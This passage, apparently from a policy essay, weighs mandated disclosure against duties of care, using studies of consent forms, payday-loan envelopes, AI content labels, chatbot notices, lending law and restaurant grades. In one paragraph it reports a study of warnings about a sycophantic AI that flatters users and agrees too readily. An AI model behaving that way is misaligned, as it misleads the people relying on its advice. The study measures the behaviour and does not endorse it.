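The figure for redesigned consent forms overstates how much they help in real studies. Understanding scores rose by 2.23 standard deviations when people imagined joining a study, but by only 0.57 when they were deciding about a real one, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Four simplified forms tested in real studies raised scores by between one and three percentage points, and none of these gains was statistically significant. In a real study of 230 cancer patients, a phone call from an oncology nurse raised scores from 66% to 83%. But conversation isn't reliable either. A group discussion with parents of malnourished children in India left scores at 73%.

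Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, tested whether people understand shorter forms better. They asked 334 American adults to imagine they were patients and gave each of them one of three forms for the same stroke-prevention study. The original had 21 pages. A 14-page version used simpler words, tables and timelines, and a three-page version followed a template from the US Food and Drug Administration. Participants then answered questions without looking back at the form. They got 65.7% right after the longest form, 79.3% after the middle one and 69.3% after the shortest, which was not significantly better than the longest. Cutting repetition improved understanding, but the improvement was lost when the form left out too much.

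At least 93% of each group felt well informed, so a company that asks its users whether a notice was clear may learn very little about whether they understood it.

Disclosure laws usually require documents because officials can check them. The trials suggest that patients learn at least as much from a person who can answer questions as from a document, but a firm with millions of users will rarely provide such a person unless the law requires it.

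### Whether understanding changes a decision

In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, better understanding had no clear effect on whether people said they would join the study. About 29% of those who read the longest form said they would probably join, compared with 19% for each of the other forms, but this difference could have been due to chance. Nishimura and colleagues found that improving consent almost never reduced enrollment in real studies.

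Medical disclosure that improves patients' understanding without changing their choices has not failed, because the purpose of consent is to let patients decide, and a patient who understands a risk may reasonably accept it. But a disclosure rule meant to replace a duty of care has to reduce harm. If people understand more but make the same choices, the rule can reduce harm only by changing what the company offers.

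The best evidence that disclosure can change decisions comes from payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday that many borrowers renew for a further fee. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2009) reports an experiment at a national chain of payday lenders. It included 1,441 borrowers at 77 stores, according to J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials (*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*). The researchers printed short messages on the envelopes that held the borrowers' cash.

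One message showed how the fees add up in dollars as a borrower keeps renewing a loan, and compared them with the cost of other credit. At a fee of $15 per $100, for example, a $300 loan costs $45 for two weeks but $270 over three months. Another message compared annual interest rates, and a third described how long borrowers typically take to repay. J-PAL reports that people who saw the dollar costs borrowed $55 (23%) less in each pay cycle than borrowers who got no such message. The interest-rate message reduced borrowing by 16% and the repayment message by 12%. Bertrand and Morse also found that the dollar message reduced the take-up of new loans by 11% over four months.

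American law already required lenders to state an annual percentage rate, but Ben-Shahar told Congress that this figure had failed to improve borrowing decisions. Unlike the required form, the envelope carried only a few figures and no legal text, and borrowers held it together with the cash. The most successful message used dollars, which people budget in, and corrected the habit of judging each fee separately instead of adding them up. Borrowers could also act on it simply by borrowing less next time, without having to find a better lender or understand a contract.

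Bubb distinguishes disclosures that instruct people, so that they can reason about a choice, from disclosures that influence them through their intuitions. He thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main criticism applies to the first kind. The envelope did some of both, because it gave borrowers accurate figures that the researchers had chosen with the psychology of borrowing in mind. A lawmaker who copies this approach has to decide which mistake people are making and which way to push them, so the government can no longer use disclosure to avoid judging what is good for people.

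Even the 11% reduction left most repeat borrowing in place. Bertrand and Morse took no position on whether better disclosure would be a sufficient policy, though they noted its relatively low cost. They also did not show that people who borrowed less were better off, since some may have paid a bill late or found money elsewhere at a higher price.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

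In all of these experiments, the person or company disclosing information had no chance to react to having disclosed it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied that reaction in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jar more closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this conflict of interest.

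Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict was secret and about $24 when the guesser knew of it. Guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 when the conflict was secret. Disclosure therefore left the people it was meant to protect worse off.

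*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) suggests two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. An adviser may exaggerate to make up for the discount she expects, and she may feel free to mislead someone who has had fair warning. Later experiments by the same researchers, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), supported both explanations. A company might similarly treat its published risk statement as permission to take the risk, though a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect may behave differently from a student advising on the value of a jar of coins.

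Other experiments have found conditions that weaken or reverse the effect. Church and Kuang (2009) let investors pay to punish advisers, and found that disclosure combined with such sanctions made advice less biased. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, so that they could report having none. Disclosure seems most likely to backfire when advisers cannot avoid the conflict and expect no consequences for bad advice. A duty that makes advisers liable for bad advice removes the second condition, so disclosure seems to complement liability more than replace it.

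### Companies and watchdogs

Few of these experiments can show how a firm would react to a disclosure law. A lender whose customers understand its up-front charges might reduce them or move the cost into a fee that the form doesn't list. Lacko and Pappalardo's borrowers compared loans that no lender had designed, so no lender could respond in either way. The payday experiment took place in real stores, but Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on a consumer credit blog, objects that it held the lender's behavior constant. A lender forced by law to use the envelopes could tell staff to play down the figures while handing over the cash.

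The experiments also compare one disclosure with another, or with none, but never compare disclosure with a duty. A court would refuse to enforce NameDrop's clause about first-born children, and that would protect the 98% who missed the clause as fully as the few who noticed it.

But laboratory results can make disclosure look weaker than it is, because participants act alone. Only about 11 of the 543 participants in the NameDrop experiment noticed the strange clauses, and they had nobody to warn. If a real network had the same terms and a million equally careless members, about 20,000 people would notice. One of them might be a journalist, and the company would have to consider that before it published the terms.

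## Experiments with AI labels, notices and explanations

An AI notice is usually much shorter than a privacy policy. A label may consist of the words "AI-generated", which people can read at a glance. Experiments with such notices can therefore test whether people act differently after reading and understanding a disclosure, which most people never do with a privacy policy.

### Labels on AI-made content

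Labels seem to do little to weaken a written argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written message in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it.

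These readers may have been right to ignore the label, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors by hand and a sound argument is no worse if a machine wrote it. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have offset some distrust. A plainer label on false text might have a larger effect.

Labels have more effect on images, perhaps because people treat a picture as evidence that something happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations but had no clear effect on whether people said they would share it. A "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and made people less willing to share the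 post. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

A platform can label an image "AI-generated" once it knows how the image was made. To warn that a post could mislead, somebody has to examine and judge it, which is closer to a risk-management duty than to disclosure. The stronger wording doesn't always have much more effect, though. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested both kinds of label on 877 Instagram users in Germany. An "AI-generated" label reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label reduced it by 0.28.

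Even people who know a video is fake may still use it as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. They also filmed a real version with an actor, and a control version in which noise covered the confession. The table shows their second experiment, which had 34 to 48 people per group.

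| What participants watched | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Control video, no warning | 10% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 86% |
| Deepfake, after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 62% |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 47% |
| Real video, no warning | 90% |
| Real video, after a false warning that it was a deepfake | 66% |

In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to find the official guilty. They acknowledge that some participants may have treated the fake video as a clue within a made-up story, so the figures may exaggerate what would happen with a real official. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) reports two more experiments in which a specific warning again removed only part of a deepfake's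 effect.

A deepfake harms a third party, the person it depicts. A warning goes to the viewers, so his protection depends on what they do with it. He would be better off if the company whose software made the video had a duty to prevent such uses.

### Content that carries no label

Labeling some posts can also change how people see unlabeled ones. If viewers expect a platform to label AI images, they may assume that an unlabeled image is genuine, or even that its caption is true.

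*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how AI labels affect people's belief in the claims that accompany images. Its 1,354 participants, from the United States and the EU, each judged 24 posts that paired true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images. When a false claim came with an AI image, people correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% of the time if it didn't. But people in the groups that saw labels were more likely to doubt true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and the absence of a label as "true". Even so, 75.7% of them wanted such labels on real platforms.

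A larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, found similar effects. In two experiments with 11,044 people, labeling only some AI images made unlabeled content seem more authentic, and labels reduced belief in posts whose claims were true. In another experiment, with more than 400 participants, an AI label made false science posts more credible and accurate ones less credible, according to The Debrief.

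Labels probably have only a small effect on belief in unlabeled content. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that a label lowered it by about 0.09 for the image that carried it and raised it by 0.019 for unlabeled images. The increase was clearest for genuine photographs (0.024), where extra trust does no harm. For unlabeled AI images it was 0.011, which could have been chance. If that estimate is right, labels lower belief in a labeled fake about eight times as much as they raise belief in an unlabeled one, so they could backfire on a platform that misses more than eight fakes for every one it labels. This assumes that rare labels would raise belief in unlabeled images as much as labels did in the experiment, where half of the AI images had them.

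*It Works When It Works* found that seeing labeled images led people to assume that later unlabeled AI images were more authentic, but also made them more suspicious in general. The two effects roughly canceled out, and which one is stronger may depend on the platform. The clearest danger comes from an old photograph with a false caption, because an AI label would never apply to it.

### Chatbots that identify themselves

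An early experiment suggested that people would avoid a chatbot once they knew what it was. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. The customers were from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When a chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

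These customers could easily act on the disclosure by refusing to buy. They learned from it who was calling, but not whether the product was worth having. Some may have avoided a bad purchase, while others may have turned down something they would gladly have bought from a person.

Later experiments found much weaker effects. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot carried no notice, and by 13.1 points when it disclosed that it was an AI and carried the EU's label for AI-generated content. The experiment was precise enough to rule out the notice raising or lowering the chatbot's influence by more than 3.7 points. People had seen the notice, since 97.8% of them remembered it correctly.

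People may have grown used to chatbots since 2019. It is also easier to turn down an unwanted sales call than to stop an argument from influencing you. A notice that a chatbot is an AI doesn't tell people what to guard against, but disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced persuasion in the 2026 experiment.

More specific warnings don't always work either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three notices on 2,610 people who dealt with a sycophantic AI, one that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. A basic AI disclosure did not measurably change what people thought of the system. Warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less inclined to return, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

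Some lawmakers want companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. MSUToday (2026) reports that there is no clear evidence that such reminders prevent attachment, and that people who feel close to a chatbot already know it isn't human. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) also found guilt, obligation and grief among teenagers toward companions they knew were artificial.

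In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, two researchers argue that these reminders could deepen the distress of users who are already isolated. They don't report a trial, and they accept that well-timed reminders may help in some settings. But a reminder can't protect people by telling them something they already know. The remedies that Namvarpour and colleagues suggest include letting users control what the chatbot remembers and helping them disengage, both of which would require a company to redesign its product.

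### The cost of admitting AI use

People often trust others less when they disclose using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found this repeatedly in *The transparency dilemma*. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and however it was worded. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a feeling that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the work. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who like technology and think AI is accurate.

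*Made with AI* combined six experiments with data from TikTok after the platform introduced AI disclosures. It found that the disclosures reduced engagement. People felt less connected to the person who had posted the content, but they didn't think the content was worse or manipulative.

Telling people that AI was used doesn't always make them respond less favorably. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that consumers responded better to advertisements when they learned that ChatGPT had helped to write them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that disclosing the use of AI in news writing reduced readers' trust only at some levels of detail.

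Where disclosing AI use reduces trust, honest users have a reason to hide it. Suppose a consultant would lose 10 points of a client's trust by admitting that AI wrote part of a report, and 25 points if the client found out later. On average, she loses less trust by hiding it if the chance of discovery is below 40%. Exposure does seem to erode trust more than disclosure does, according to Schilke and Reimann in *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, an article for the University of Arizona. A legal requirement to disclose won't change the consultant's calculation much unless someone can detect the AI's work or punish her for hiding it.

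There is less evidence that people actually hide their AI use. Schilke and Reimann measured how others judge people who disclose it, which establishes a motive for hiding it but not how often people do so. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labeling on social media, likewise says only that falling engagement "could disincentivise disclosures". Hiding AI use may not protect the user anyway. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought even the real photograph was AI-made. Believing that an image was AI-made reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was authentic. Labels modestly reduced such penalties. An outlet whose readers already suspect it of using AI may therefore lose little by admitting it.

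A trust penalty could also do some good, since a firm that expects one may stop using AI where its customers object. Similarly, some advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments avoided conflicts of interest that they would have had to disclose. But the penalty applies to any use of AI, whether careful or careless. If the logistics company tests its hiring software for bias and a competitor doesn't, both have to post the same notice. Applicants may then distrust them equally, in which case the notice gives neither company a reason to test.

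### Explanations of automated decisions

An explanation gives people more information than a notice because it describes how the system reached a particular result. In the hiring example, a recruiter might read it before deciding whether to follow the software's ranking, and the applicant might read it after her rejection.

The danger for the recruiter is *overreliance*, accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) separates remedies that push users to weigh the evidence themselves from those that tell them more about the system, such as its reasoning or how certain it is. An explanation alone is the second kind, and it doesn't reliably make people more critical. According to earlier research summarized in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations keep people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile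 than trusting it.

A recruiter can check the software's claim that an applicant has no forklift license against her application, but he has nothing to check an "overall fit" score of 41 out of 100 against, and the number may only make the ranking look more precise. Laboratory studies may also understate how hard the recruiter's task is. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that they have mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers, whereas a recruiter seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

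An accurate explanation can still leave bias undetected. Suppose hiring software ranks a woman low and lists a three-year gap in her work history as the reason. The recruiter finds the gap on her application and trusts the ranking more than before. He can't tell from her case alone that the penalty falls mainly on women. That pattern shows up only in a comparison across applicants, which a duty of care would require.

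Experiments on overreliance study people who use an AI's advice, so they provide little evidence about the people it turns down. The applicant can benefit from an explanation if the software got her dates wrong and she has a right to correct them. If the dates are right, she could use the explanation as evidence in a discrimination claim, but only if a law prohibits the penalty. She could also look for an employer that doesn't use the software, but she may not find one if the other logistics companies in her area have bought the same product.

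## Field studies of disclosures addressed to consumers

American lenders, doctors and food companies have had to disclose information to consumers for decades, so researchers can also study how disclosure works in real markets. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that these disclosures have failed. Their 2014 book opens by suggesting that mandated disclosure may be the most common and least effective regulatory tool in American law, according to *More Than You Wanted to Know*, an online summary of the book (Ben-Shahar, 2014).

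### The case against disclosure

According to Bubb, the book's main examples are consumer credit, medical consent and privacy policies. The book accepts that some disclosures improve understanding, but argues that people still understand far too little to decide well. It also cites lawmakers' frequent rewriting of disclosure rules as evidence that the rules fail. Congress simplified its 1968 loan disclosure law in 1980 because the forms were hard to follow, and reformers made the same complaint after the 2008 financial crisis. But legislatures also keep revising tax and building codes, so revision alone doesn't prove failure.

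In the law review version of their article, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) blame the failure of mandated disclosure on the incentives of lawmakers, the incentives of the companies that disclose and, above all, the limits of the people who are supposed to use the information. Lawmakers want a quick response to each scandal, and disclosure offends almost nobody. They ignore the fact that each new notice takes some of the public's attention away from every other notice. Ben-Shahar gives the example of a mortgage form that a federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, tested and improved. The form did well in the laboratory, but at a real closing it is one of a stack of forms that no single agency can shorten.

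A company complies by handing over the required form, whether or not anyone understands it, so it gains little by making the form clearer. Many readers don't want to make the decision at all. Bubb repeats two of the book's examples. Half of the patients in one study wanted their doctor to choose the treatment, and employees in another typically spent less than an hour planning their retirement investments.

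Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't expect journalists and other information intermediaries to make disclosure mandates work. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, they argue that intermediaries can do their work without disclosure laws. American environmental groups, however, built their factory rankings from compulsory pollution reports. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also decline to name a replacement because they think nothing is lost by abandoning a rule that doesn't work. So even if they are right about disclosure, it doesn't follow that a duty of care would do better.

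### Replies to the critics

Bubb objects that the book judges disclosure by whether people make well-informed, well-considered decisions. By that standard, a rule can fail even if it reduces harm. When Starbucks had to post calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6%. Surveys found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calories, but more customers mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice, so the posted counts apparently worked as a reminder. Similarly, one study estimated that graphic warnings on cigarette packets reduced the share of Canadians who smoke by 12% to 20%.

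Bubb also describes a study of salad dressing that tests unraveling outside the laboratory. Before a 1990 law made nutrition labels compulsory, producers usually labeled their low-fat dressings and left the others unlabeled. The unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat. If shoppers had assumed the worst about every unlabeled bottle, they would have learned nothing bad about the fattiest ones from compulsory labels. But sales of those dressings fell significantly once they carried labels, so some shoppers must have underestimated the fat in them until the law required producers to disclose it.

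Bubb thinks the book also dismisses too quickly the success of restaurant hygiene grades, which one study credits with a 20% fall in foodborne illness in Los Angeles. He concludes that lawmakers should judge each disclosure on its own evidence, without presuming that disclosure works or that it doesn't. He expects this to lead to the repeal of many existing rules. He also doubts the more favorable results of Fung and colleagues, who report that six of the eight policies they examined in detail were at least moderately effective.

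Another law professor, replying in The Regulatory Review, argues that the book confuses disclosures required by law with fine print that companies write to protect themselves. Much of what people click through, such as the terms for Apple's iTunes, is the companies' own fine print, which no law required. The professor cites fuel-economy figures and companies' financial reports as examples of useful disclosure, but doesn't measure their effects.

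A disclosure can succeed by these standards and still be a poor substitute for a rule about conduct. Bubb argues that if officials know which choice is right for most people, a direct requirement will often work better and have more predictable effects. When the US government raised fuel-economy standards for cars and redesigned the fuel-economy label, it could estimate the standards' effects, but the Environmental Protection Agency admitted that it might not know how buyers would respond to the label until it was in use.

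### Who opens a software license

Defenders of fine print argue that it doesn't matter if most buyers never read it. If enough careful buyers refuse bad terms, and the seller can't tell who is careful, the seller has to offer everyone good terms. Economists call this the *informed minority* argument, and American courts have relied on it when enforcing contracts that almost nobody reads.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) estimated how many shoppers read software license agreements. They tracked 45,091 households' visits to 66 software companies' sites, page by page, for a month. Only 0.1% to 0.2% of shoppers opened the license agreement for at least one second. Bakos and colleagues (2014) found the same rate with 90 companies, and most shoppers who opened a license read at most a small part of it.

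Suppose a software firm earns $50 from each sale, and a fair refund policy would cost it $1 per customer. With 100,000 customers, the policy costs $100,000. If 0.2% of customers read the license and leave because it offers no refunds, the firm loses only 200 sales, worth $10,000. It would have a reason to offer refunds only if more than 2% of customers read the license and would leave without them. Using real costs for a different term, maintenance and support, Bakos and colleagues found that sellers would rather lose every informed shopper than provide it. They think this would probably hold even if ten times as many people read the license.

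Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licenses of small companies and of suspicious products such as free software. They seem to read the license when they expect trouble and otherwise trust a well-known company's reputation. Reputation may also discipline sellers, which the browsing data can't measure. But the data show that the shoppers who read the terms are far too few to make sellers improve them by refusing to buy.

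### The time needed to read privacy policies

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor calculated how much time people would need to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. Assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute, the policies of the 75 most popular websites would take an average of 10 minutes each. The average American visited about 1,462 websites a year, according to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*. Reading each site's policy once would therefore take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

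That is about 30 eight-hour working days, well short of the 76 that Ben-Shahar cited to Congress, but still far more than anyone would spend. McDonald and Cranor valued leisure time at a quarter of people's wages and working time at twice their wages, and put the cost to the United States at about $781 billion a year. Their estimate doesn't include the time people would need to compare sites' policies and choose the site that protects them best.

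The figures are estimates of the burden if people read the policies, which almost nobody does. They apply to a system in which the US government let companies decide whether to publish a policy and punished those that broke their published promises. Requiring every company to publish one would add to the reading. Shorter policies would reduce it, but reading one-minute policies at 1,462 sites would still take a user about 24 hours a year, whereas a duty to handle data carefully would take none of the user's time.

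### Truth in lending

Loan disclosure has a better record, at least where regulators enforce it. The US Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to disclose a loan's terms, most importantly its *annual percentage rate* (APR). The APR is a standard measure of yearly borrowing cost that lets people compare loans of different lengths. The Act also bars lenders from advertising only "low monthly payments".

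Before the act, many lenders quoted no interest rate, or quoted a "simple" rate that was about half the APR. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 for furniture and repays $1,200 in 12 monthly installments. The simple rate is 20%, but the APR is about 35% because she repays part of the loan every month and has the use of the full $1,000 only until the first payment.

*Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2007) used a 1983 national survey that asked people how much they would expect to repay on a loan, and what interest rate that implied. More than 98% underestimated the rate, and the median answer was too low by 25 percentage points. A lender could exploit this mistake by offering a $10,000 car loan at "either 10 percent, or 48 low monthly payments of $278". The second offer has an APR of 15% and costs about $25 a month more than the first, but a borrower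 who badly misjudges rates may think it is cheaper.

To find out whether the law prevented this, Stango and Zinman used differences in its enforcement. Federal supervisors regularly examined banks. They didn't examine finance companies, which make loans but don't take deposits, so those companies' compliance depended more on the threat of lawsuits. Consumers and their advocates filed more than 17,000 suits under the act between 1969 and 1980. A reform that took effect in April 1981 limited penalties and made it harder to sue. After that, finance companies risked much less by breaking the law, while little changed for banks.

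Stango and Zinman tested whether people in the survey who misjudged interest rates more badly also paid higher rates, and whether this depended on the type of lender and the date of the loan. Most of the loans were for cars. They could also compare loans held by the same household, which removes lasting differences between households, such as a poor credit record. Households that misjudged rates more badly paid about three to four percentage points more on finance-company loans made after the reform, but not significantly more on bank loans or on finance-company loans made before it.

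This is good evidence that disclosure can protect the people who are easiest to mislead without requiring them to become good at arithmetic. Better awareness of rates may have played only a small part. Bakos and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which the share of families who could state their loan rates accurately rose from 14% before the act to 21% afterward. But the APR was a single figure that every lender calculated the same way, and it was the correct answer to the question borrowers were getting wrong. Borrowers also had alternatives, since half of American counties had at least nine bank or other lending offices.

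The protection depended on enforcement. Finance companies had to disclose the APR both before and after 1981, but the gap between more-biased and less-biased borrowers appeared only once breaking the law became cheaper. In 1985, the Federal Trade Commission began checking car-loan advertisements and found thousands of finance companies breaking the rules. Eight percent of them didn't comply even after the agency contacted them.

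In the published version of the study, however, Stango and Zinman (2011) found that the cost of complying with the law appeared to raise interest rates overall, so they could not say whether borrowers as a group paid less. Strong enforcement may have helped the most confused borrowers partly at the expense of other borrowers.

### The credit card law of 2009

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 both mandated disclosures and directly limited what banks could do. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues estimated the effects of each, using records for 160 million accounts at the eight largest US card banks.

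The disclosure on the monthly statement showed customers how long they would take to clear their debt if they made only the minimum payment, and what that would cost in total. Next to this, the bank had to print the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months, with its total cost. Defenders of disclosure recommend something close to this, with a few dollar figures calculated for the individual customer and delivered with the bill.

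The limits on fees began in February 2010, when banks could no longer charge a customer for exceeding her credit limit unless she had agreed in advance to such fees. From August 2010, penalty fees had to be "reasonable and proportional", which in practice capped late fees at $25, or $35 if one of the customer's last six payments had also been late.

The law took effect just after a financial crisis, when borrowing was changing for other reasons. To separate its effects from those of the crisis, Agarwal and colleagues compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. The same bank divisions usually issued both, and business owners also had to guarantee their debts personally. Fees on the two kinds of card had moved together before the law, so a drop in consumer fees alone was probably due to the law.

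| | Fee limits | Repayment disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on customers | Fees fell by 1.6% of balances a year | Accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3% |
| Estimated saving per year | $11.9 billion | At most $57 million |

The fee limits therefore saved customers about 200 times as much as Agarwal and colleagues' upper estimate for the disclosure. The limits saved people with low credit scores about $58 per account each year, compared with about $8 for everyone else.

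The study found no sign that banks recovered the lost fees by raising interest rates, though it could not rule out that they recovered up to 61% of them on low-score accounts. Even if banks had recovered that share from all customers, the remaining saving would be about $4.6 billion, or about 80 times the disclosure's maximum. The study also did not find that banks cut lending, although its estimate for new accounts was imprecise. It covered less than two years after the main rules took effect, so banks may have found new fees later. Agarwal and colleagues cite other research finding that banks recovered about 30% of what they lost under a separate cap on debit card fees.

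The $57 million figure is calculated as if everyone who switched to the 36-month payment had previously paid nothing, which probably overstates the disclosure's benefit. It is also calculated as if their balances stayed the same, but a customer who kept up the higher payments would owe less each month and save more interest over time. Correcting for this could raise the estimate several times over, but even ten times $57 million would be less than 5% of what the fee limits saved. The disclosure might also have done more if it had been better placed, since many people who banked online would have seen the figures only if they opened the full statement.

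### What the comparison can show

Few studies compare disclosure with a substantive rule as directly as this one. A single law introduced both measures in the same year for the same banks and customers, and Agarwal and colleagues used the same method to measure the effect of each in dollars.

Still, the two rules dealt with different problems, since the disclosure was meant to make people repay faster and the limits lowered fees. Some people have good reasons to repay slowly, such as having no spare cash, and the disclosure hasn't failed them if they keep doing so. An ideal test would have limited fees for some customers and only disclosed them more clearly to others. The period before the law gives a rough idea of how the second group might have done. Lenders already had to disclose their terms under the Truth in Lending Act, yet customers with low credit scores were paying fees equal to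 almost 15% of their balances each year.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the limits worked because banks had been earning money from charges that customers overlooked, and customers would not have accepted a higher interest rate as readily. If customers had noticed every fee, a bank that had to cut one charge could have raised another by the same amount without losing anyone. The limits therefore saved customers money in the situation where disclosure tends to fail. But most of that saving was a transfer from banks to customers, whereas a duty of care is supposed to prevent losses, such as injuries, that leave society as a whole worse off.

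The fee limits included a consent requirement as well as price caps. For people with low credit scores, more than 60% of the reduction came from fees for exceeding the credit limit, which fell almost to zero when banks had to get customers' agreement before charging these fees. Banks still let many customers go over their limits, but mostly stopped charging for it. Customers who ignored the bank's request owed no fee, whereas ignoring a notice under an ordinary disclosure rule still leaves them having to pay.

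The late-fee rule was a price cap, so a bank could comply by changing one number in its billing software, and a regulator could check that number against the law. A company under a duty of care has to work out for itself which harms are foreseeable and which precautions are worth their cost, and a court may later disagree. The rules turned the phrase "reasonable and proportional", which sounds like a duty of care, into fee limits of $25 and $35. The study is therefore strong evidence for clear limits on conduct, but much weaker evidence for a general duty of care.

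A comparable rule for hiring software would cap the gap between men's and women's scores. Regulators could enforce it almost as easily as a fee cap, but legislators would first have to decide how large a gap to allow.

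## Field studies of whether publication changes the publisher

A company may improve its record because it knows others will see it, even if its customers do nothing. Economists have looked for this effect among restaurants, water suppliers, mines, factories and food manufacturers. Firms' records sometimes improve for other reasons, so a good study compares them with similar firms whose records were not publicized.

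### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but until then restaurants did not have to show diners the results.

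In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined the county's inspection results with restaurants' sales-tax records and hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its score. Afterward, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

Jin and Leslie also looked at illness, because inspectors might have become more generous once a grade could cost a restaurant money. They found that the grade cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, more than diners moving to cleaner restaurants could explain.

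This result, which Bubb cites in defense of disclosure, became a standard argument for it. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had accepted the result when they designed a randomized trial of grades in Seattle, but they found that food-poisoning admissions fluctuate so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. To see why Los Angeles was different, they collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009, and counts of the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

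The longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state in the years before the grade cards. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across southern California, and it fell at least as much in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, as in neighboring Los Angeles.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
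|---|---|---|---|---|
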